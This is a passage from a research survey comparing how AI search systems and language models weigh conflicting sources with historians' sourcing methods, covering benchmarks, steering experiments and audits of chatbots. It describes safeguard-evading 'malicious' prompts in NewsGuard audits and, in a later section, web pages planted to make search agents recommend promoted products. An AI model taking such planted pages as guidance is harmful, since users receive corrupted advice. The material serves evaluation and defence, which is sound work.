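Recording where each claim came from would avoid some of the guesswork. Muslim scholars developed a way to do this for hadith, which are reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said or did. They attached to each report the chain of named people who had passed it on, graded these narrators for honesty and accuracy, and examined the content separately. *Grading the Narrators* (Raja, 2026) adapts the method to AI systems that collect and rewrite information. Here a narrator can be a publication, a program that extracts text, a language model or a person.

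A chain gets the grade of its least reliable narrator, and a gap in the record limits it to a weak grade. Agreement can raise a claim's grade only if the chains share no narrators and at least one chain is good enough. Scholars of hadith also watched for a *madār*, or pivot, a single narrator shared by several apparently separate chains, like the parish register in the clerks' case.

Grading a chain by its weakest member can still overrate it. Ezra Stiles's second-hand account of Lexington had been through three retellings. If each had a 90% chance of being accurate, the chance that all three were accurate would be only 0.9³, or about 73%. Raja acknowledges a version of this problem, noting that two passes through the same error-prone step are worse than one.

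The framework combines the chain's grade with a check for contradictions. If a claim from a reliable chain contradicts existing knowledge, a person reviews it. In one of Raja's examples, a textbook's formula for the momentum of a photon conflicts with the classical formula for momentum. Both are correct in their own domain, so the reviewer keeps both and notes the domain where each applies.

Raja tested the system on 20,000 claims from physics textbooks, with simulated processing errors. The system held back all 4,057 test claims that had passed through a narrator it had graded as rejected. Most of these claims were probably sound, because that narrator introduced errors only 15% of the time. The system assigned suitable grades to three of the four simulated narrators, but had too few examples to grade the worst one, which had an 18% error rate.

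The system was also too cautious to be useful in this form. None of the claims it released had a simulated error, but in the main comparison it released at most 4.8% of the claims. Its content checker couldn't evaluate most textbook prose, and the system withheld claims that the checker couldn't evaluate.

Its test of independence checks for shared narrators, related language models and a common upstream source. In one trial, the test treated English Wikipedia and Simple English Wikipedia as independent and raised the claim's grade in all 603 cases. But Raja points out that editors often write Simple English articles by simplifying the English ones. The trial shows that the test works as designed, but not that it can detect independence. The test would also accept the BBC article as confirmation of Wikipedia's date for the watch unless someone had recorded that the journalist used Wikipedia.

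### Working out lineage from the documents

Whether a model discounts copies depends first on whether the text says they are copies. When given the sources and how dependent the reports are, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol discount copies almost perfectly without being instructed to. Claude Haiku 5.5 needs the instruction even with the same information. Gemini 2.5 Pro gives unlabelled copies some weight as additional support, and discounts copies too heavily when told their origin. Llama 3.2 and phi4 count copies as additional support even when told their origin, although a table of origins helps Llama somewhat.

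Opus and Sol have not been given the harder test of detecting copying from the articles alone, so these results do not show how well the newest models would do this. There is some reason for caution, because Krishna and colleagues, whom Shao and colleagues cite, found that models gave too much credit to evidence from the same medical trial even when they could recognise the connection.

Copying by people is harder to detect than copying by machines. Comparing names and figures identified most machine rewrites, but only 11 of 63 pairs in which human journalists had worked from the same source. A journalist who rewrites an agency story usually adds a local name, a figure or another quotation, so the article looks like new reporting. The added material may well be independent, but the central claim still depends on the agency. Lineage therefore has to be traced for each claim, since two articles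 can be independent on one point but not on another.

A source's stated origin can also be false. Kawada and Kellis show that a model can't establish where a message came from if anyone could have written the same text. In their experiments, models accepted more wrong answers when the user said a calculator had shown the answer than when the user said they believed it. Better evidence of origin has to come from outside the text, such as from a digital signature that the system checks before the model reads the message.

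Metales and colleagues suggest looking at agency credits, ownership, times of publication and shared errors. Historians have long used shared errors to trace copied manuscripts, because independent writers often agree on the truth but seldom make the same unusual mistake. This method works only if the reader knows or suspects that the shared detail is a mistake. Wikipedia and the BBC gave the same year for the Casio watch, but that suggests copying only to someone who has reason to doubt the year.

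## Benchmarks of real documents that disagree

Researchers can control what a model knows by inventing people and outlets, but a search assistant has to read real web pages. These pages may disagree because one is out of date, because their authors mean different things by the same word, or because nobody has settled the question. Several benchmarks therefore use pages that search engines return.

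### Which web pages convinced models in 2024

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) presented an early example, ConflictingQA. The researchers used GPT-4 to write contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They then searched Google for pages on both sides and kept the most relevant passage from each, usually a few hundred words. The version for Llama 2 has 238 questions and 2,208 passages.

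A model was given one passage that supported "yes" and one that supported "no", and had to answer "yes" or "no" using only those passages. A passage's win rate is how often the model gave the answer that passage supported. If a passage is paired with five opposing passages, each in both orders, and the model gives the answer it supports in 7 of the 10 comparisons, its win rate is 70%.

In four of the five models, all except GPT-4, passages closer in meaning to the question won more often. Ease of reading and variety of vocabulary made no difference. The researchers also had a model edit the passages. Putting "The following text is about the question" and the question itself at the top raised the win rate substantially, although it added no evidence. Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral had no effect or made a passage less convincing, compared with adding "Thanks for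 reading!" at the end.

Wan and colleagues conclude that models depend too much on relevance and ignore features that people find important. The claim about relevance is well supported, but ignoring those features is less clearly a fault, because a reader who can't look up a reference has little reason to be impressed by it. Several of the historians in Wineburg and McGrew's website study trusted a misleading article partly because it had a list of references.

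The experiment also didn't test sourcing, because the models weren't given web addresses, publication dates or page headings. Schuster and colleagues point out that it examines what evidence convinces models, but not whether it matters who provides that evidence. In one Reuters passage on aspartame, the head of the International Sweeteners Association dismisses a review of the cancer risk. A historian would notice that the speaker represents the industry, but measures of relevance and style don't capture this.

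The forced choice and the wording of the questions may also have affected the results. *MillStone* (2025), a study of how open-minded models are, does not use ConflictingQA's prompts because they may strongly bias the answer.

### Later evidence on relevance and references

The models in that study are long out of date, but newer work confirms that relevance matters. For *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) collected 158,099 answers to commercial questions from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. They compared pages on the same website so a site's popularity couldn't distort the result. Pages received 15.5% more citations when their best paragraph matched the questions one standard deviation better.

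Naming an author made no clear difference to how often a page was cited. Pages with a named author had 14.9% more citations across all websites, but the advantage disappeared within a website, because sites that name authors tend to receive more citations for other reasons. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) looks at how much a cited page influences the answer. Influence had a correlation of 0.43 with the page's relevance and 0.29 with its quality, both as rated by a language model.

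The evidence on references is more mixed. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's search was more likely to retrieve pages that cited sources in the text, and more likely to cite those pages once retrieved. The effects were 1.34 and 1.22, where 1 means no difference, compared with 2.11 and 1.17 for pages with statistics. Wan and colleagues added references to pages that lacked them, but these pages already had their references and statistics, and may have been better in other ways. ChatGPT may also cite a page without accepting its claims over those of another page.

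Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024), in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, matched 1,329 claims from fact-checking sites with web passages, for a total of 5,490 pairs. Half of the passages took no clear position on the claim or gave too little information to settle it. No single feature of the text, such as its length, explained much about whether models used a passage. Properties connected with the passage's source mattered more.

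That resembles sourcing but may have another explanation. One of the recorded properties is whether a passage came from a fact-checking site, and a page from such a site is likely to reveal the verdict. A model could follow the page for that reason, without considering who wrote it.

### Conflicts that call for different answers

Many of the passages that ConflictingQA treats as disagreeing don't contradict each other. For the question "Are coral snakes found in Africa?", one passage supports a yes because Old World coral snakes live there, while another describes the coral snakes of the south-eastern United States. Both are correct, so a model that must answer yes or no has to reject or ignore a true passage.

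Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, built a benchmark around such differences. It has 458 questions, some from ConflictingQA, with an average of about nine Google results each. Two annotators with training in linguistics decided why the results for each question differed, if they did, and a third reviewed the decision. Each type has its own appropriate response:

| Type | Questions | Example | What the results contain | Appropriate response |
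|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | When did the Titanic set sail? | 10 April 1912 from Southampton; 11 April for a stop in Ireland | Give the date without hedging |
| Complementary information | 115 | Who has the biggest airport? | Saudi Arabia by land area; Atlanta by passengers | Combine the answers |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | Where did the hot dog originate? | Frankfurt and Vienna both claim the sausage | Describe the dispute neutrally |
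| Outdated information | 62 | How many people have been on the International Space Station? | 244 in 2021, 258 in 2022, 279 in 2024 | Give the latest figure |
| Misinformation | 5 | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | 4 April 2017; 30 May 2017 | Give the correct date and disregard the other |

The space station and *Prison Break* questions call for choosing one answer. All three figures for the space station were right when they were written, so presenting 258 and 279 as rival claims would suggest a dispute that doesn't exist. For *Prison Break*, another result lists 4 April as the season's first date and 30 May as its last, so whoever gave the wrong date probably confused the two. A historian would want this kind of explanation, because an error is easier to dismiss when its origin is clear.

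An answer to the hot dog question should report both sides. One model instead gave the history of the Chicago-style hot dog and left out the dispute. The airport question also needs more than one answer, but a model that presented Saudi Arabia and Atlanta as conflicting answers would be wrong, because the two claims use different measures.

Short extracts can also make sources seem to conflict. For the question "When did Toyota first come?", the extracts in the search results gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, among other dates. The full articles showed that these dates referred to different events, such as the start of a division or the release of a car. Cattan and colleagues therefore gave the models longer passages, along with each page's address, title and, where available, date.

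### How much it helps to know the type

With an ordinary prompt, the models gave the appropriate kind of response 59% to 68% of the time. When the prompt named the correct type of conflict, this rose to between 88% and 91%, an average gain of 24 percentage points. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning before it answered, show where the gain came from:

| Type | Ordinary prompt | Model first predicts the type | Model told the type |
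|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Complementary information | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |

A quarter of the questions involve conflicting opinions. The model's score on these rose by 51.7 points when it was given the type of conflict, which accounts for about 13 points of its overall gain of 21. Without that help, models tended to present only one view, or several with a strong bias towards one. On questions with a single correct answer, they often made the opposite mistake and hedged.

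Information about the type hardly changed how often the models included the correct fact when there was one. The rate stayed close to 90%, so a benchmark that measured only this rate would have shown almost none of the improvement.

The gain shows that models can write a suitable answer once they know why the sources differ. It is much weaker evidence that they can work out the reason themselves, because telling a model that it has "conflicting opinions" is a strong hint to report both. When asked to name the type, the models were right only 53% to 65% of the time. Gemini's own predictions still helped it a great deal with conflicting opinions but made it slightly worse on questions without a conflict.

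Gemini 2.5 Flash also graded all the answers, including its own. On a sample of 100, its grades matched human grades 89% of the time, which is reliable enough to detect differences this large.

A historian might object to the rule for conflicting research. Cattan and colleagues put contradictory findings and questions without a historical consensus in the same category as matters of opinion, and expect a neutral summary for all of them. In one of their examples, on whether fasting is good for people with diabetes, one result reports benefits in "a few small human studies" and another says that people with diabetes should avoid the diet. A careful reader would consider how strong those studies are. But a model could lose the mark for doing so and favouring one side, and could get it for giving equal space to a weak study and a strong one.

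The benchmark is also a weak test of whether models reject false sources, because only five of its questions involve misinformation. Cattan and colleagues think misinformation is rare among the top ten results because search engines rank unreliable pages lower. They chose the questions deliberately, so the numbers don't show how common each type of conflict is in ordinary searches.

### Reporting every answer and its reasons

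ConfRAG (2026) tests whether a model can report disagreements fully by grouping the different answers, covering all of them, and including the reasons behind them. It has 1,814 questions with an average of 9.6 passages each, and 57.2% of the questions involve contradictions.

For the Casio watch, a good response would list the company's page under 1989 and the Wikipedia and BBC articles under 1991, then say what supports each year. This is closer to a historian's work than picking a year, because readers can see the basis for each claim. But a model could do this without noticing that the BBC had probably copied Wikipedia, or without judging which year is right.

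Earlier models had trouble even reporting that two passages disagreed. *WikiContradict*, a 2024 benchmark, uses contradictions that Wikipedia editors had marked. Given two contradictory passages, all the models tested struggled to write an answer that reflected the conflict. They had particular trouble when they had to infer the conflict, as they would if one passage gave a woman's year of birth and another gave an age that didn't fit.

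People don't always agree about conflicting documents either. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* includes claims for which people found the evidence contradictory. The annotators' agreement was 0.586 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so some of a model's apparent errors on such material may be reasonable disagreements with the people who wrote the answer key.

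### Text against a database

Search systems also draw on knowledge graphs, databases that store facts as short statements linking two things, such as "Richard Nixon, place of death, New York City". *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a knowledge graph contradicts a text. Its benchmark, ConflictQA, has the same name as an older dataset.

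The questions come from existing collections and the correct text is based on Wikipedia, but the conflicts are artificial. GPT-4o invented plausible wrong answers, and the researchers put these into either the database facts or a new passage in the style of Wikipedia. They warned the models in the prompt that the evidence might be inconsistent.

These are the percentages of exactly correct answers on 802 questions that either source could answer alone:

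| Model | No conflict | False database facts | False text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76.3 | 7.6 | 52.4 |
| GPT-4o | 85.4 | 32.7 | 46.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 87.3 | 32.1 | 51.9 |
| o3-mini | 86.9 | 38.0 | 52.6 |

The sum of the last two columns roughly shows how well the models could tell true evidence from false. Suppose a model can't tell which is true and follows the database 60% of the time. It will be right 60% of the time when the text is false and 40% when the database is false, for a total of 100. A model that always recognised the truth would total 200. GPT-5.1's total is 84, and o3-mini's is 91.

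The totals slightly understate the models' judgement, because the models also made mistakes when there was no conflict, and replies that gave both answers counted as wrong. Even so, the scores seem to reflect a preference for one format much more than an ability to find the truth.

The preference depended on how the model answered. Models tended to follow the database when they replied directly, but many moved towards the text when they reasoned step by step, citing its "detailed context". In one case, the database correctly listed New York as the place where Nixon died, while an invented passage gave Los Angeles. GPT-4o first gave both cities, but after reasoning step by step it chose Los Angeles because the passage was more detailed. Detail is poor evidence of truth when anyone can make it up, as the novel among the Lexington documents shows.

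Zhao and colleagues then had models list every possible answer with an explanation before choosing one. This raised GPT-4o's score from 32.7% to 43.1% when the database was false, but lowered it from 46.6% to 41.9% when the text was false. Most of the change therefore came from a weaker preference for the database, and a small part came from better judgement.

The test is harsh in that the models had no information about who compiled the database or wrote the text, so they could tell which was right only from memory. A historian who didn't remember where Nixon died would report both cities and look for another source. GPT-4o's first reply came close to that but received no credit under the strict measure.

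### Documents that contradict a model's memory

Artificial tests make conflicts with a model's memory look more common than they are. In CounterFact, a widely used set of short invented statements, 97% of the passages that supported a claim contradicted what Llama 3.1 8B had learned. Hagström and colleagues found such conflicts much less often in passages from the web. They also found that models seldom react against real passages, though they sometimes react against artificial ones.

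Even a rare conflict can do harm if the false document is convincing. *The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu et al., 2026) tested models on 4,800 false claims based on distorted news stories. Each model rated its belief in each claim from 1 to 5, first without evidence and then with fabricated evidence that looked credible. Belief rose by 93% on average. GPT-5's average rating rose from 1.94 to 3.91 for the most subtle claims and from 1.19 to 2.86 for claims that plainly contradicted known facts.

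The second increase is more worrying than the first because the model had good reason to reject the plainly false claim and had done so a moment earlier. A model may never have learned about the event behind a subtle claim, so it is reasonable for apparently good evidence to affect its belief. Human experts judged 89.5% of the fabricated evidence credible too.

In *The Facade of Truth*, reasoning made one model easier to mislead. Qwen-turbo gave the subtle claims an average score of 4.05 when it reasoned first and 3.36 when it didn't. The paper suggests that reasoning models give more weight to a consistent story than to their prior knowledge. Its fabricated evidence was all on one side, so the model had no opposing document to reason about. In the SMeL Test, by contrast, reasoning seemed to help models choose between contradictory documents.

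The false evidence also changed 29% of GPT-5's recommendations when users asked questions such as whether they needed a vaccination, often from cautious advice to advice that could do harm.

A warning placed before the evidence helped. In it, a second model described what the evidence seemed designed to make readers believe. When GPT-4.1 wrote the warnings, GPT-5's rating of the subtle claims fell from 3.91 to 2.81. GPT-4.1 had also written the fabricated evidence, which may have made the evidence's purpose easier to recognise. With warnings from Qwen2.5-72B, the rating fell only to 3.51.

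Wineburg's historians asked what the author of the Warren letter wanted readers to believe. But all of these claims were false, so a warning that made models distrust everything would also have looked successful. Gemini 2.5 Pro overreacted in this way after reading a note that several reports were reprints.

### Turning trust in documents up or down

Researchers can also change how much a model trusts documents by altering its internal activity. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, did this in four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They compared a model's activity when it read a question alone, such as "What is the capital of France?", with its activity when a false statement came first, such as that the capital is Lyon. At any point in the model, this activity is a long list of numbers. The average difference between the two cases gives a direction,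 v, which they added to the activity while the model answered:

new activity = old activity + α × v

A positive α moves the model towards its memory, and a negative α moves it towards the document. With a suitable positive value, Gemma 2 9B gave the answer from memory 80.9% of the time, up from 32.8%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from 33.7% to 56.8%. A negative value also improved scores on other tasks. On RGB, a test that includes deliberately false documents and gives credit for following them, it raised Gemma's score from 71% to 88%.

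These results show that the direction controls whether a model relies on documents or memory, regardless of which is right. Moving a model towards its memory helps when the document wrongly says Lyon, but hurts when the document correctly reports last week's election. Even without a conflict, moving a model towards its memory lowered accuracy on questions it otherwise answered correctly to between 81% and 98%, depending on the dataset.

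A system may also fail to find documents that contradict what a model has learned. *Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026) presents a benchmark for this retrieval step, which tests whether systems still cover what the documents support when it conflicts with the model's knowledge.

### How historians use what they already know

Historians also bring beliefs to a document, but they use them for more than deciding whether to accept it. In the Lexington study, JM's knowledge of colonial disunity helped him understand the purpose of the Warren letter, rather than giving him an answer that competed with the letter's.

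Background knowledge can also mislead, as it may have with the word "peasants" in Stiles's diary. Historians can often guard against this by identifying where a belief came from and checking it, which is hard for a model to do with something it learned in training.

Some of the tests rule out this use of knowledge. Wan and colleagues told models to use only the passages, and the prompt in *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) also forbids outside knowledge. This makes it easier to see how a model treats the documents, but it also prevents the model from placing them in their historical context. A model that followed the instruction strictly couldn't read the Warren letter as JM did.

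### What the scores leave out

*From Evidence to Judgment* comes closest to asking for a model's reasons. The model has to go through the documents one by one, name the type of conflict and plan its answer before writing it. But it labels each document only as supporting an answer, partly supporting it or irrelevant, and doesn't have to consider who wrote the document or why. *ConflictScore*, which measures how models handle conflicting evidence, also treats all documents equally. The paper acknowledges that its measure can't distinguish a dispute between two good sources from one caused by a conspiracy website.

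Learn2Discern and the SMeL Test measure whether the source matters, but mostly with claims or documents that researchers made up. The benchmarks of real pages don't measure this. Cattan and colleagues gave models the address of every page and many of the dates, but didn't vary them to see whether the answers changed. A model could answer that 279 people have visited the space station by comparing the dates on the pages or by picking the largest number, and it would receive the same mark either way.

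## How AI search products handle sources in use

In most of the experiments and benchmarks so far, researchers chose the documents. When someone asks ChatGPT, Gemini or Perplexity about the news, the product selects what to search for and which pages to read and cite. Auditors test the whole product by asking it questions and grading the answers.

An answer can mishandle sources in four ways. When asked about the Casio watch, an assistant could give the wrong year, give the right year but link to a page that doesn't mention it, rely on the BBC article when Casio's own page was available, or state one year without saying that its sources disagreed. Few audits measure these failures separately.

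### Two rounds of the broadcasters' study

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is a joint study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of four assistants 30 questions, in 14 languages. They began each question with a request that the assistant use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Journalists then graded 2,709 answers.

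They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. One answer could have several problems. The results also varied greatly between products:

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

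Gemini raises the overall figure considerably. The other three assistants average about 34%.

The BBC had run the first round alone and published it in February 2025. Among answers in the BBC's own sample, the share with a significant problem fell from 51% in the first round to 37% in the second. Assistants also refused fewer questions, so they didn't improve by avoiding the hard ones. But the testers switched to the assistants' free versions for the second round, which makes the comparison less exact.

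When the EBU published the 2025 results, it said it was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly. It was still citing those results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), so the figures describe products that are well over a year old.

A historian would also notice that the graders were journalists working for broadcasters, which compete with assistants for audiences, and that the report recommends giving broadcasters more control over how AI companies use their work. This is a reason to look closely at the individual examples, which readers can check, and to be cautious about the percentages, which depend on what each journalist considered significant.

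### Wrong facts and repeated falsehoods

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, regularly tests whether chatbots repeat false claims from the news. Its researchers ask about each of ten false claims in three ways, which Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025) describes as neutral, leading and malicious. A leading question assumes the claim is true, and a malicious one tries to get around the chatbot's safeguards.

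| Date of audit | Chatbots | Answers repeating a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 10 | 18% |
| July 2025 | 11 | 20% |
| August 2025 | 10 | 35% |
| January 2026 | 11 | More than 28% |

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares the two August audits, but its *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives a rate of only 20% for July 2025, so nearly all of the year's increase appeared in the last month. The choice of claims could easily cause this. With 11 chatbots, each claim accounts for 33 of the 330 answers, so a single claim that fooled every chatbot every time would add ten percentage points.

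The figure of more than 28% comes from NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). NewsGuard tested the same 11 products again in May 2026, but its public summary gives no overall rate.

Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that between the two August audits, companies gave chatbots access to the web and made them decline fewer questions. As a result, chatbots can both refute and repeat more false claims. For example, a chatbot that once refuted 50 of 100 claims, repeated 18 and declined to discuss 32 might now refute 65 and repeat 35.

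The figures for individual products are even less precise. The Decoder reports that in August 2025 Claude repeated false claims 10% of the time and Gemini 16.67%. Each product was tested on ten claims with three kinds of question, so these percentages represent three and five answers out of 30.

In July 2026, NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR asked six chatbots 30 questions, none of them malicious, about false stories from Russia, China and Iran. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. An answer counted as a debunk only if it challenged the story at the beginning, examined the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion.

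NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines, which most audits don't do. It counted a search as a failure if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood. Chatbots left false stories unchallenged less often than search results did, and the AI summaries above those results did so most often. Google objected that such questions are rare. That is a fair reason not to treat the figures as an error rate for everyday searches, but it doesn't affect the comparison between products.

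Chatbots do better on ordinary news questions. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six models with web search 2,100 multiple-choice questions in six languages about same-day BBC reports. Accuracy ranged from 69.0% for GPT-4o mini to 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. In a one-day check, accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 17 percentage points when the models had to write their own answers.

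The models did much worse when a question contained a subtle mistake. In one case, the BBC had reported a figure of 53% from the Center for Progressive Reform, but the question attributed it to the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. On questions like this, Grok 4 was right 70% of the time and GPT-5 only 19%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet noticed 78% of the mistakes but answered only 46% of the questions correctly, so a model can recognise a problem and fail to act on it in real searches too.

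### Links that don't support the answer

The broadcasters' 31% figure for sourcing faults combines claims that the cited page doesn't support, answers with no sources, and statements about sources that are wrong or impossible to check. The BBC/EBU toolkit published with the study lists such errors separately, including giving the wrong origin for syndicated material, which could make a reprinted agency story look like a newspaper's own reporting.

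In March 2025, Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested citation alone by giving eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asking for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools got more than 60% of 1,600 queries wrong. Pasting any of the excerpts into Google brought up the original among the first three results, so the obscurity of the articles is unlikely to explain the failures. But identifying an excerpt is an unusual request, and a tool that does it badly might still link correctly to the pages it used for an ordinary answer.

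More recently, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis checked ordinary answers in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. NPR reports that the cited pages didn't support about one in nine factual claims. Only a small fraction of those claims were invented, and the rest lacked citations. This rate can't be compared with the Tow Center's, which counts failed identifications rather than claims within answers.

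The number of links is a poor guide to whether an answer is right. Suzgun and colleagues found that GPT-5 cited a page in 97.8% of its answers and was right 85.0% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cited pages less often, in 84.7% of its answers, but was right 93.7% of the time.

### Poor sources and better ones out of reach

A linked source can fully support an answer and still be unreliable. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, the assistant relied on a satirical radio segment and presented its jokes as fact. It also used a Wikipedia page that attributed a claim to "some media outlets", citing a paywalled *Le Monde* article. BBC/EBU describe this as a chain of sourcing claims that comes to a dead end. The request for Radio France sources may have led Gemini to the segment, but a historian would still have noticed that it was satire.

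Propaganda audits check who publishes the pages that AI search products cite. Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reports one such audit by the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders. In a separate test, NPR and NewsGuard found that, for the most part, AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as search engines linked to them.

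Claude cited such sites more often when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. The sites may have misled it, or they may have been nearly all it could find. NPR cites a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, which found that AI tools make more mistakes when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

Products may also use a weaker source because they have no access to a better one. The BBC blocks some AI companies from collecting its pages and has threatened legal action. Three of the six models that Suzgun and colleagues tested almost never cited the BBC, although every question came from a BBC article. Grok 4 cited it in 28.5% of its answers, which may reflect how it collects pages more than how it judges sources.

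All six models did worst in Hindi, averaging 79% accuracy, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. For Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Suzgun and colleagues sent all the questions from servers in the United States, which may have brought up more English pages than a user in India would see.

### Disagreements that readers don't see

None of these audits separately reports how often answers hide disagreements between sources. The broadcasters' figure of 14% for missing context comes closest, but it also includes answers that lack background information. The benchmarks of real documents showed that whether an answer should report a disagreement depends on the type of disagreement, so an auditor would first have to work out why the sources differ.

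Sometimes an answer includes a warning where few readers will see it. When NPR and NewsGuard asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had never published it, and the claim came from a video that imitated the magazine. Meta AI added in the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation. That is better than no warning, but anyone who read only the beginning would have seen a false claim attributed to a respectable source.

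ChatGPT handled another question more like a historian would. When the researchers asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, it pointed out that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and related accounts, and that nobody had publicly audited them.

Answers can also hide differences between places or dates. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that none repeated the main falsehoods behind its more sensitive political questions, but several gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied to all of it, and some presented outdated information as current.

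An audit can count a disagreement between sources as a model's error. According to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a BBC Hindi article said that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant mariners, while an English-language industry site gave 10% to 12%. A model that used the industry site answered 10% and was marked wrong. A careful reader would report both figures and ask whether they count the same workers in the same year, but a multiple-choice question doesn't allow that response.

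### Recommending what manipulated pages promote

Some publishers write pages specifically to influence AI answers. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, measured how often this works on search agents, which are models that can run several searches before they answer. They asked 13 models for recommendations on health, finance, law and consumer technology, and replaced some of the real search results with pages promoting a particular product or service. Their main measure was:

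endorsement rate = answers recommending the promoted target / all cases with manipulated results

The experiment tested each model on 264 manipulated cases and 44 with unaltered results. The endorsement rate averaged 13.4% and ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. Two newer Gemini models also had rates above 20%. The experiment guaranteed that the manipulated pages would appear in the results, so these rates don't estimate how often users get corrupted advice.

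Gemini 3 Flash's endorsement rate rose sharply as the number of apparently separate sources in agreement increased, but repeating the same source made almost no difference. Llama 3.2 had responded similarly to copied news reports.

The endorsement rate also understates the influence of manipulation. With the most effective type of manipulation overall, 15% of the answers that didn't recommend the target had still moved noticeably towards it. Models were also poor judges of the damage. On consumer technology, they gave their own corrupted answers an average credibility of 0.61 out of 1, while a separate model that didn't know about the manipulation gave them 0.30.

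A general instruction to examine and cross-check sources lowered the rate by 7 to 11 percentage points in the three models that received it. The best of them still endorsed the target in 6.1% of cases.

The two models with the lowest rates differed in how well they judged sources. In a smaller test, Chen and colleagues asked models to recommend add-on software for AI agents. GPT-5.4-mini recommended an invented add-on in all ten manipulated cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended none, but in eight of ten cases with no manipulation it denied that the genuine software or a suitable add-on existed.

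### Whether agents look beyond the page

Search agents have the tools to look up who is behind an unfamiliar page, as fact-checkers do, and the number of searches they run gives a first indication of whether they use them:

| Model | Searches per case | Endorsement rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.36 | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.31 | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4.90 | 9.1% |

Of the three models, the one that searched most was the easiest to mislead. Chen and colleagues think that GPT models relied more on what they had learned in training, while Claude often identified the planted pages as possibly coordinated and answered from other pages, neither of which requires checking who published a page.

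To find out whether agents read laterally, researchers would have to examine the wording of each search and whether its results changed the answer. Counting searches isn't enough, because an agent that searches five times for the best product is still reading what sellers say about themselves, while one search for the company's owner could reveal the problem. ChatGPT's comment on the Taiwanese petition looks like the result of lateral reading, but it could also have come from a page that had already traced the numbers.

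Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again usually produces a better answer. This is one expert's experience, but users can easily try it themselves.

### Did the search fail, or the reading?

Audits of products in use reveal problems that tests on a fixed set of documents can't, such as blocked publishers, English pages displacing Hindi ones, and answers that change from day to day. Audits also include the badly worded questions that people ask. But a wrong answer alone doesn't show whether the product failed to find a good page or found one and misread it.

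Suzgun and colleagues tried to separate the two by having three language models classify all 1,497 errors in their main test. These four categories cover most of them:

| What went wrong | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Found nothing sufficiently relevant | 38.8% |
| Used a related source with different details | 32.7% |
| Found evidence but overrode it with its own reasoning or beliefs | 8.2% |
| Found the right source but misread it | 3.3% |

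They conclude that over 70% of the errors came from retrieval, not reasoning. The evidence is good where the product found nothing useful, but weaker where it used a related source, because models help choose the search terms and decide which results to rely on. For example, choosing the industry site's figure for mariners over the BBC's is partly a judgement about sources, even if the search engine ranked the industry site first.

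The three models that classified the errors all agreed on only 54.5% of them. The questions also made search failures likely, since most required a detail from one recent article. Answers to questions about a disputed event, with good pages on both sides, would depend more on how the model weighs what it finds.

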